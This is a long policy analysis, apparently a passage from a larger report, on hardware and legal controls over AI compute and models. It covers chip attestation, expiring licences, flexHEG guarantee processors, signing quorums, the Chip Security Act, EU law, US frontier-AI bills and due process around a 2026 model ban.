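Attestation means that a chip supplies signed evidence about its own state. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence does this on the company's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Software on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, which the GPU signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

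Passing an attestation check shows that nobody has altered the chip's firmware or configuration, but doesn't identify the program the chip is running. To attest to the program, the chip would have to run it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. A developer could then prove to a regulator that a training run had stayed below a computing limit, or had included a particular safety test, without handing over the model's weights.

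Ansari thinks workload attestation on AI chips still needs research. The protected areas on GPUs did not yet cover jobs spread across many chips, and developers train leading models on thousands of them. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into SGX, a protected area that Intel built for ordinary processors.

A government could use attestation to identify exactly whom to punish, even though attestation does not stop a chip from running. A regulator able to ask for proof that a data centre had trained no dangerous model could also ask for proof that it had run only approved models.

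### Licences that expire and remote shutdown

Ansari describes the engineer James Petrie's circuit design for a chip that enforces its own licence. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, who signs a reply containing the number and an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key that its manufacturer permanently wired into it, then adds the allowance to its balance. An old licence can't be reused because each licence must contain a new random number. Every computation reduces the balance, and when the balance reaches zero, the chip starts to produce faults and becomes useless.

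Petrie proposes making the lock hard to remove by scattering thousands of small copies of it across the chip. This would add little to the chip's cost, because ten thousand copies of up to 40,000 transistors each would total at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

The political harm could be much greater, because the issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. A ministry that wanted to punish a cloud company for hosting an opposition newspaper could let the company's licence lapse and blame a backlog, and there would be no order for a court to review. If the chips' public key is permanent, the company can't switch to a more trustworthy issuer without replacing them.

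A government might prefer to send a shutdown command only to chips it believed were stolen, but a smuggler could block the command by disconnecting those chips from the internet. An expiring licence closes this gap because a disconnected chip eventually stops working. The remote-disabling schemes that Ansari reviews mostly work by withholding a licence. One variant, region locking, disables a chip that cannot verify its location. A damaged cable could therefore shut down a hospital's computers, whereas under a simple location check it would have prompted an inspection.

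| Mechanism | What the operator gains | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A limit on how far the chip is from a known point | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant hardware | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| Attestation | Evidence of the chip's configuration and, in future, its workload | Research needed for use by regulators | Firmware checks on recent Nvidia chips |
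| Expiring licence | Power to stop a chip by not renewing | Near-term using existing commercial security features; research needed to resist determined attackers | Circuit designs and some of the components |
| Remote disabling | Power to stop selected chips | Research needed; politically speculative | Proposals |
| Approval by several parties | A veto shared among them | Speculative | No prototype |

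The mechanisms that would stop smugglers most reliably also draw the strongest objections. A foreign buyer might tolerate a server that could determine which country its chips were in, but would have much more reason to refuse chips that another government could turn off. If enough buyers switched to chips without the mechanism, it would no longer protect anyone.

Strong mechanisms are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. People who share Barnett's view that governments must act on hardware soon therefore want the research to start before anyone has agreed on who should control the mechanisms.

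### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, called a flexHEG, that aims for strong enforcement without one controlling party. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The design is meant for rival states that would each accept limits on AI if they could be sure the other was keeping to them, but would not let the other's inspectors read their models.

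The design places each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. Guarantee processors on many chips can combine their records into one claim, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. The other state can check the signatures on that claim without seeing the exact amount of computing, the training data or the weights.

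A guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It could stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, or block a very large run until several states had approved it. The power to set and change the rules could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a required minimum number of states acting together.

Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so that every state could look for hidden functions. But a published design does not show that a factory followed it, so the states would also have to monitor how the enclosures and guarantee processors were made. They could agree to open a random sample of finished devices and compare them with the plans. This would destroy the sample, but a state that hid a switch in thousands of devices would run a high risk of discovery.

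The enclosure also has to resist the chip's owner, who may be a government with excellent laboratories and years to work in private. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the device's secret keys, so it can no longer sign claims. The mechanism could also ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

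This protects owners from one kind of off switch, but the design contains another. To keep security fixes and rules current, the guarantee processor could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. The updates would then work like licences, because whoever had to sign them could stop every chip by withholding them.

The same problem affects one of the proposal's most attractive uses, in which a developer sends an encrypted model to flexHEG devices in another country. Users there could run the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues call this irrevocable access. A hospital abroad that ran Fable 5 this way could have kept using it after the US government's order of June 2026. But if an American agency alone signed the updates, the hospital would have had at most three months before its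 chips stopped working.

The suggested baseline rules include "irrevocably allowed workloads". If no update could remove such a rule, and the chip could apply it without updates, a hospital might be able to keep using the chip to read scans during any dispute. But the guarantee processor would need a reliable way to recognise that work, or people would disguise forbidden training runs as scan analysis.

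FlexHEG remains a proposal. Commercial chips already have some of its parts, such as keys built in at the factory and firmware that the chip checks before it starts. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Strong physical security alone could take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published figures on how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic. Ansari also argues that the enclosure only has to reveal tampering, as inspectors' seals do at nuclear sites, not prevent it. This standard is more realistic, but it works only if the states have agreed on what happens after somebody breaks a seal.

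### How many signatures

Suppose five governments control the rules on a set of chips. One of them proposes an abusive rule, such as blocking a rival's universities, and each of the five has a 20% chance of signing it. At another time, someone proposes a justified rule, and each has a 10% chance of failing to sign, whether from suspicion, domestic politics or plain slowness. If the governments decide independently, the number of signatures required has these effects:

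| Signatures required | Chance that the abusive rule passes | Chance that the justified rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | Less than 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring more signatures reduces the risk of abuse but increases the risk of deadlock. Three or four look reasonable here, and four is the better choice if adopting a wrongful rule would do more harm than failing to adopt a needed one.

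But governments do not decide independently. If three of the five are close allies that always sign together, requiring three signatures gives the alliance full control, and the chance that the abusive rule passes rises from 5.8% to 20%. Requiring four signatures lowers that chance to 7.2%. Who the signatories are therefore matters more than how many there are, and a group that included rivals would protect users better than a larger group of allies.

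The effect of a quorum also depends on whether its signatures keep a chip running or stop it. If the chips need four of five governments to sign a licence renewal, any two can stop them by refusing. If they need all five, every government has its own off switch, which the quorum was supposed to prevent. At the failure rates in the example, a unanimous renewal would also fail by accident 41% of the time. When a renewal needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals block it.

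If the chips instead keep running until a quorum votes to stop them, deadlock doesn't harm honest users, but a smuggler can disconnect the chips before the order arrives. Requiring three of five governments to approve each renewal is a compromise, since blocking one also takes three. A long grace period after a failed renewal would give honest users time to object, but it would also let smugglers use the chips for that much longer.

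A chip could, in principle, enforce a rule without giving any one party an off switch, but practical problems remain. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control or settled how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens if a signatory does not respond. The system is also mainly meant to help states that distrust one another, yet they would need enough trust to set it up together.

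### Nvidia, China and the Clipper chip

Nvidia makes most of the chips these proposals would cover, and it opposes any mechanism that could turn them off. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. It argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who stole the means to operate it could attack all of these systems. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

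Nvidia has a large commercial interest in foreign buyers' trust, but the security argument against an off switch is sound. A key that can stop millions of chips would be among the most valuable things a hostile intelligence service could steal. A quorum reduces this danger because a thief would need several keys held in different countries, but it does not protect against a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures.

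Foreign suspicion began well before any such law existed. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia already had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. It could not easily prove this, because a buyer can hardly rule out hidden functions by inspecting a chip whose design is secret. That difficulty is the best argument for an open design like flexHEG's. The episode also suggests that even a modest American tracking rule could cost American companies sales.

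Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a precedent. The National Security Agency designed this encryption chip for telephones, and the US government announced it in 1993. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to a call. This was a quorum of two out of two, but both agencies answered to the same president, so it offered less protection than a quorum of two independent parties would.

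In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the system. The chip attached a data field to each call so that investigators could find the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that field. Because such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a computer could try false fields until it found one that the other phone would accept. A skilled criminal could therefore use the government's strong encryption without giving investigators access, while ordinary users remained open to wiretaps. Few private customers wanted the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

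A location check is far less intrusive than Clipper, which gave the government a way to hear what people said. Clipper is a closer precedent for licences and flexHEG, where a government or group of governments would hold keys to equipment that other people owned. Like Clipper, these controls could restrict honest users while a capable adversary found a way around them.

### The Chip Security Act

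The main US bill on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said a country that exports advanced chips needs "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

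*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that the committee passed. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips in foreign countries, so that people could reliably verify whether a chip had been illegally diverted. Location signals are one option, but Commerce could choose periodic audits of the buyer's site instead. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to borrow or return the missing chips. A location check would be harder to fool this way because it can run every day.

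In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. Fleet Intelligence already does much of what the bill would require, which makes his account easier to believe.

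On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

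On the day of that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act is likely to become law, although its final text could differ from the committee's version.

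### Whether location checks would stay location checks

Supporters of location checks respond to concerns about kill switches by saying that a check cannot disable a chip. This is true of the delay measurement and of Nvidia's current software, which TechSpot reports can show where GPUs are but cannot turn them off or change how they behave. The software's code is open, so customers can see what it collects. Supporters also argue that checks could make trade freer. The text of the 2025 bill in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling would let more international partners receive larger shipments with less delay. If so, an honest buyer in Malaysia might gain more than it lost.

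The limit is less secure than the reply implies, because an operator can punish a user even if the chip has no off switch. A government that knows where a company's chips are can block the company's next shipment, and Nvidia can withdraw support. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* refers to a report that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. For a company that has to buy new chips every few years, losing that status could be almost as damaging as losing the chips it has.

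Customers have also quickly lost some of their ability to refuse monitoring. In December 2025, Nvidia described the monitoring software as optional. Less than a year later, it announced that one group of foreign customers would have to use it. Those customers can no longer refuse the software and remain in good standing, though its technical abilities may not have changed.

Adding the power to disable a chip might not require new hardware either. Recent Nvidia chips run only firmware that the company has signed. In principle, Nvidia could write a version that stopped working without a recent location check, and the chips would run it. Nvidia says it would never do this, but a government could try to order it to. Owners could keep the old firmware, but they would miss later security fixes. They would not have that choice if regular updates were compulsory, as flexHEG would allow.

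The bill offers only partial protection against such a change. The committee's version is about verifying whether chips have been diverted, and a court might hold that shutting down a chip goes beyond that. But its definition of a chip security mechanism covers any security function in software, firmware or hardware, and Commerce chooses among them. If tracking located thousands of smuggled chips and nobody could disable them, the scandal would put pressure on legislators to require more than tracking.

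Congress could strengthen the limit by stating in the act that no required mechanism may slow, stop or alter a chip, and that the data it collects may be used only to detect diversion. A later Congress could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so in public. Separating the location check from the maintenance software would also let a customer prove where its chips were without revealing how heavily it was using them. Customers could then compare each new firmware version with the last one, and run a chip on a disconnected machine to see whether the location check shut it down when no landmark could reach it.

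## The case for control under public rules

People who hold the third main position on access controls would limit every power to control access without abolishing it. For example, a law could allow chip trackers but bar them from ever slowing or stopping a chip. People who hold this position accept that some models are too dangerous to give to everyone at once, and that whoever controls access will have reasons to misuse it. They would allow restrictions only if the grounds are public, an identifiable person answers for each decision, and the people affected can challenge it.

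### What supporters ask for

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that a government may reasonably review powerful models before their release. A consultant on AI governance, she would judge any such review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

- Which models does the review cover?
- How long can it last, and what happens if the government has not decided by then?
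- Who gets early access, and why them?
- What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong?
- What will the government tell the public, and when?

Outsiders can't answer these questions about the framework of August 2026, because it is secret.

De Mooy's own answer to the second question is the most demanding. The developer could release the model once the time ran out, and an agency that wanted a longer delay would have to name a legal power and give its reasons. The agency would choose from a fixed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of set length, or restriction under a named law. When OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, customers knew of no end date or legal basis, so they could not tell which of these outcomes they faced.

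Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, although he deeply distrusts the present administration. He would require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction. These safeguards would apply whichever law the government relied on, which matters because the export law used against Anthropic in June exempts most decisions from ordinary legal challenge.

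Companies also benefit from shared rules. A developer that negotiates alone with a government has little leverage, as RUSI argues, but one that follows the same published standard as its competitors can point to it when officials ask for something extra. RUSI proposes holding governments to principles that security engineers already apply to employees, such as granting only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Under these principles, the 30-day government preview needs a justification. Thirty days may be the minimum for a hacking review or, as RUSI puts it, "simply the period that proved negotiable".

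Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision was still reversible. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary naming the person who decided. They worry mainly that nobody will stop a dangerous system, but the same record would be useful when an official stops a harmless one. In June, it would have shown whether anyone at the Commerce Department questioned the evidence against Fable 5 before the letter went out.

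### Ten safeguards and what they cost

| Design choice | Abuse it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouring allies under a standard nobody can check | Developers can train a model to score just below the line |
| Written reasons | Inventing a justification after the event | Drafting takes time, and the reasons may point attackers to a flaw |
| Rules based on conduct | Excluding people for their nationality, owner or opinions | Attackers and defenders can behave alike, so some attackers get in |
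| Time limits | Letting an emergency measure become permanent | A dangerous model may go out because the reviewers were late |
| Independent appeal | Letting officials or companies judge their own mistakes | Reviewers need expertise and perhaps security clearance, and will readmit some attackers |
| Court review | Using powers that the legislature never granted | Judges can be slow and often defer to officials on security |
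| Split authority | Acting on one person's grudge or interest | Delay, and deadlock if the parties disagree |
| Disclosure of who has early access | Rewarding donors or one political party | Attackers learn whose accounts are worth stealing |
| Equal-treatment duties for providers | Starving a competitor's product of a model | Lawsuits over which customers are alike |
| Access for independent evaluators | Restricting a model on claims that no outsider has tested | More people handle a dangerous model, so a leak is likelier |

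Several of these safeguards are weak on their own. An applicant who does not know why they were rejected has nothing to rebut on appeal, and the reasons are of little use if nobody can compare them with a published rule.

The drawback of a time limit depends on who does the reviewing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's testing body, would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but developers could go ahead if it did not finish on time. If CAISI had too few staff to meet the deadline, models could be released without a full evaluation, so a government that wanted weak reviews could underfund it.

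Authority can be split by requiring several governments to approve a rule for AI chips, or by separating the job of setting a standard from the job of applying it. The executive order of June 2026 gives both jobs to the director of the National Security Agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. The national standards agency, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so a water utility could find out whether it qualified.

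These centres take no money from AI developers, which helps protect the public from lax reviews. They protect developers less well from vindictive reviews, because they work under Defense Department contracts. In a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company would have reason to doubt their independence.

### The human-rights test

International law already has a test for restrictions on access to information. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may limit that freedom only for certain aims, including national security, public health and other people's rights, and the limit must meet three requirements.

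- **Legality.** The restriction rests on a law that people can read, and the law is precise enough to guide their behaviour and restrain officials.
- **Necessity.** The restriction addresses a real danger that a milder measure would not.
- **Proportionality.** The harm it does is not excessive compared with the danger.

The June 2026 order does poorly on legality. The export regulations are public, but a reader could hardly have predicted that asking a chatbot a question would count as an export, and the letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Preventing serious hacking is a legitimate aim. On necessity, Anthropic's evidence that other public models could find the same flaws suggests the ban removed little danger. A classifier that blocked the disputed technique was a milder measure, but it did not exist on 12 June, so a short suspension of Fable while Anthropic built it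 is easier to defend. The nationality rule is hard to call proportionate, since it covered millions of people with no interest in hacking.

Publishing the rules is not enough to pass the test. China's standard for chatbots is public and precise, but it lists harm to the country's image as a risk, and Article 19 does not recognise that as a reason to restrict information.

Enforcement varies. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but declared that people cannot rely on it directly in American courts. The European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar test, which the court in Strasbourg enforces. These treaties bind states, so a company that closes an account on its own initiative generally doesn't have to meet the test.

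### What European law already requires

The EU's AI Act puts some of the safeguards into law for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model through an API or the source code, and bring in independent experts. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. RUSI contrasts this published basis with the classified threshold in the American executive order.

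Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", a vaguer standard for a more drastic measure. The developer has a right to a hearing, except in urgent cases, and can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts. These provisions do not give its customers a right to a hearing.

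The Commission could begin enforcing these powers only in August 2026, so there is little experience of using them under pressure. No court has yet settled how much evidence a withdrawal needs, and it is unclear whether a judge could suspend a mistaken one before the developer lost its customers. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to a body that can also punish them, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

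The Digital Services Act does more for individual users. A hosting service that suspends someone's account for breaking its rules has to give reasons. An online platform must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not leave the decision entirely to software. A user who disagrees with the outcome can go to a certified outside body, although that body's decision does not bind the platform. The AI companies' current appeals processes offer no comparable outside review. But legislators wrote the act for services that store and spread what users post, and an API that returns private answers may fall outside its strongest duties.

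The act also has a useful model for emergencies. In a crisis that threatens public security or health, the Commission can require the largest platforms to act, but the measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate. They can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by at most three more.

### A duty to treat customers equally

Limits on governments would not have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut the coding tool's access to Claude over its reported sale to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) recount in *AI Neutrality* that Anthropic gave Windsurf no more than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

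Ramzanali and Rajan propose a duty like those the law has placed on telephone companies and, since at least the fourteenth century, on English innkeepers. A company that sold access to a model through an API could not unreasonably discriminate among similar customers in price, speed, quality or access. The rule would also cover the company's own products, so Anthropic could not give its coding tool better service than a rival's. Companies would have to publish their policies on refusing service, but they could still charge more for better service and act against fraud or security threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of spending on model APIs in 2025, a concentration high enough to make the duty worth considering.

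Much would depend on which customers count as similar. OpenAI would probably argue that Cursor stopped being like other coding tools once it belonged to SpaceX, whose companies OpenAI accuses of breaking its terms. SpaceX would call that a pretext. Cursor's users might leave before a court decided.

The proposed law also has an exception that a government could abuse. A provider would have no duty to an organisation on a federal list of national security, intelligence or law enforcement risks. Officials who wanted AI companies to drop a critic could put the critic on such a list. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows that a company can be listed within weeks of a contract dispute. Congress could limit the exception to listings that the organisation had a fair chance to contest.

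### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals to regulate the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The two bills differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Unless the law also set a deadline, officials could stop a release by failing to answer. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would have to act, and presumably explain itself, to stop a model. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

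The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew. Such limits may be a sensible response to AI that automates its own development, but a regulator that could set a different pace for each company could also favour one of them. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months, so the government would have its strongest power before the full system of standards was in place.

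Supporters of public rules care most about time limits and appeals, which Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover. The original FRONTIER bill sets out both in detail. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, under which an independent verifier would identify a dangerous product and a state or federal attorney general could then go to court. The July bill gave the decision to the Commerce Secretary. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

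None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Center for American Progress also mentions an AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to address some of the same problems. Bills on kill switches were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again. SAFE AI is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican backer.

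### The June ban, day by day

If the July bill had been law on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary could have issued an emergency order against Fable 5 instead of using export controls, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

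In Anthropic's account of the bypass, Fable found a few minor flaws, which falls far short of that. Its argument that other models found the same flaws would help it less than it appears to, because the bill disregards dangerous information available elsewhere only if people can get it from something other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic could still argue that help anyone can get from GPT-5.5 is already publicly available.

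If the Secretary went ahead and Anthropic applied the next day for a hearing and for the order's removal, the timetable would look like this.

| Day | What the bill requires | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (12 June) | The Secretary first offers a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explains in writing why there is no time. The provisional order describes the danger and its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would help | Comply and start on the fix |
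| 3 (15 June) | Four congressional committees receive the order and its basis | Put its case to their members |
| 15 (27 June) | The Secretary answers the request to lift the order | Apply again if it has new facts |
| 31 (13 July) | The Secretary rules after a hearing, in which the government has to show adequate evidence | See the information behind the order and reply to it |
| 38 (20 July) | The provisional order ends, unless a published final order has replaced it | Challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington |
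| 128 (18 October) | A final order issued on day 38 ends, unless the Secretary makes a new finding | Challenge a renewal in the same court |

Anthropic would have gained most on the first day, because this order would have had to state the conditions for lifting it. In June, officials gave conflicting accounts of what would end the ban. The Secretary would also have had to lift the order once Anthropic met the conditions, and could not have kept issuing provisional orders on the same facts.

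But the real ban ended on day 18, before the ruling on day 31 and before any court could have considered the order. The Secretary could have chosen the hearing officer, so Anthropic would have had no independent review for up to 45 days. Only the developer, not the customers who lose access, can ask for a hearing. An order may apply to "categories of persons", so the Secretary could still have barred every foreigner.

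The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over a restriction that bypassed it. But the protection depends on the stated reason, so an official who cited the risk that military intelligence services would get the technology, as the Commerce Department partly did in June, could argue that the clause did not apply.

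A better version would have a judge review the order within about two weeks, while it stayed in force, and let the court examine secret evidence in private. Federal courts already work to a similar timetable, since a temporary restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days.

### Whether approval before release is constitutional

A system like MONITOR's could face a challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher think Congress could write an approval system that would survive such a challenge (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025). They favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the same institute as Barnett, but they take the opposing arguments seriously.

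The answer depends partly on what counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They think weights are different, because the numbers instruct a machine and express nothing to a human reader. They compare weights to object code. In *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court treated object code as less expressive than source code. That ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers as the user's speech, partly because the First Amendment also covers people's right to receive information.

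If releasing a model is protected, a licence requirement needs clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These safeguards resemble De Mooy's demands, so American courts might require much of what supporters of public rules already want. The July FRONTIER bill looks weak on access to a court. Before a final order, a judge could hear only claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A developer that disputed only the Secretary's facts would have to wait for the final order.

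The legal standard would also depend on what the government restricted. A rule that applied regardless of a model's subject matter would have to serve an important public interest. A rule against particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this stricter standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States.

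Banning the publication of AI research would be harder to defend, because the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government persuaded a district judge that a magazine's planned article on how a hydrogen bomb works would cause such harm, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

An approval system also gives officials an opportunity to censor. Conner can easily imagine an administration secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. A court would almost certainly reject such a demand if it were discovered. Requiring every condition to appear in a written decision would make secrecy harder, though an official could still make the demand by telephone.

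### Secrecy, speed and capture

Security officials can object that public rules help attackers. De Mooy replies that export controls have worked with public thresholds for decades. A company could look up which encryption key lengths needed a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An AI rule could likewise cover any model able to break into a well-defended network without help, while the test network stayed secret. But developers can work around some published thresholds. Several laws set theirs by the amount of computing used in training, so a developer can stay below the threshold and improve the model later with methods that need less computing. De Mooy would therefore use computing only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

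Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify a record's contents, but never its existence. This works well for a decision about a model. A list of trusted partners is harder to handle, because thieves could use the names to choose targets. The government could publish the criteria, the number of partners and their sectors, and give the names to an inspector and to Congress. This would not expose every favour, but an inspector from outside the administration would notice if the list included one political party but not the other.

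The objection that review is too slow applies mainly to review before an emergency order. A provisional order takes effect at once, so later review does not delay protection. Slow review then hurts the restricted company more than the public. The July bill allows up to 135 days of restriction before the first renewal, so a developer could win in court after losing most of its lead over open models. Agreeing on shared standards is also slow. RUSI would start with minimum disclosures, such as what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must show, and leave formal standards for later.

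The most serious objection is that captured institutions will publish criteria, write reasons and hold hearings, and the favoured company will still win. Rosenbacke and colleagues give examples of supervision that existed on paper but failed in practice. American regulators let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Swiss financial regulator had doubts about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power. Those supervisors were too lenient, but one that answered to a vindictive government could be too harsh, and giving it the authority to stop a model would create another gatekeeper.

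Supporters of public rules test whether a supervisor has been captured by asking who can dismiss them and who pays them. A hearing officer appointed by the Commerce Secretary fails this test. Supporters also want a count of how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If an appeals office upheld the original decision in all of its first 500 cases, all 500 decisions may have been good, but an outside auditor should read a sample. Employees can also provide information, since they may be the first to see that the published criteria are not the real ones. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July FRONTIER bill left out the whistleblower protections of an earlier proposal.

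None of this would restrain a government that controlled the courts and ignored the law. Where courts are independent, though, written reasons can expose a bad motive and make an abuse easier to argue in court. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic relied partly on the Pentagon's memo. A written record doesn't guarantee that judges will agree, however, and the D.C. Circuit saw no retaliation in the related case.
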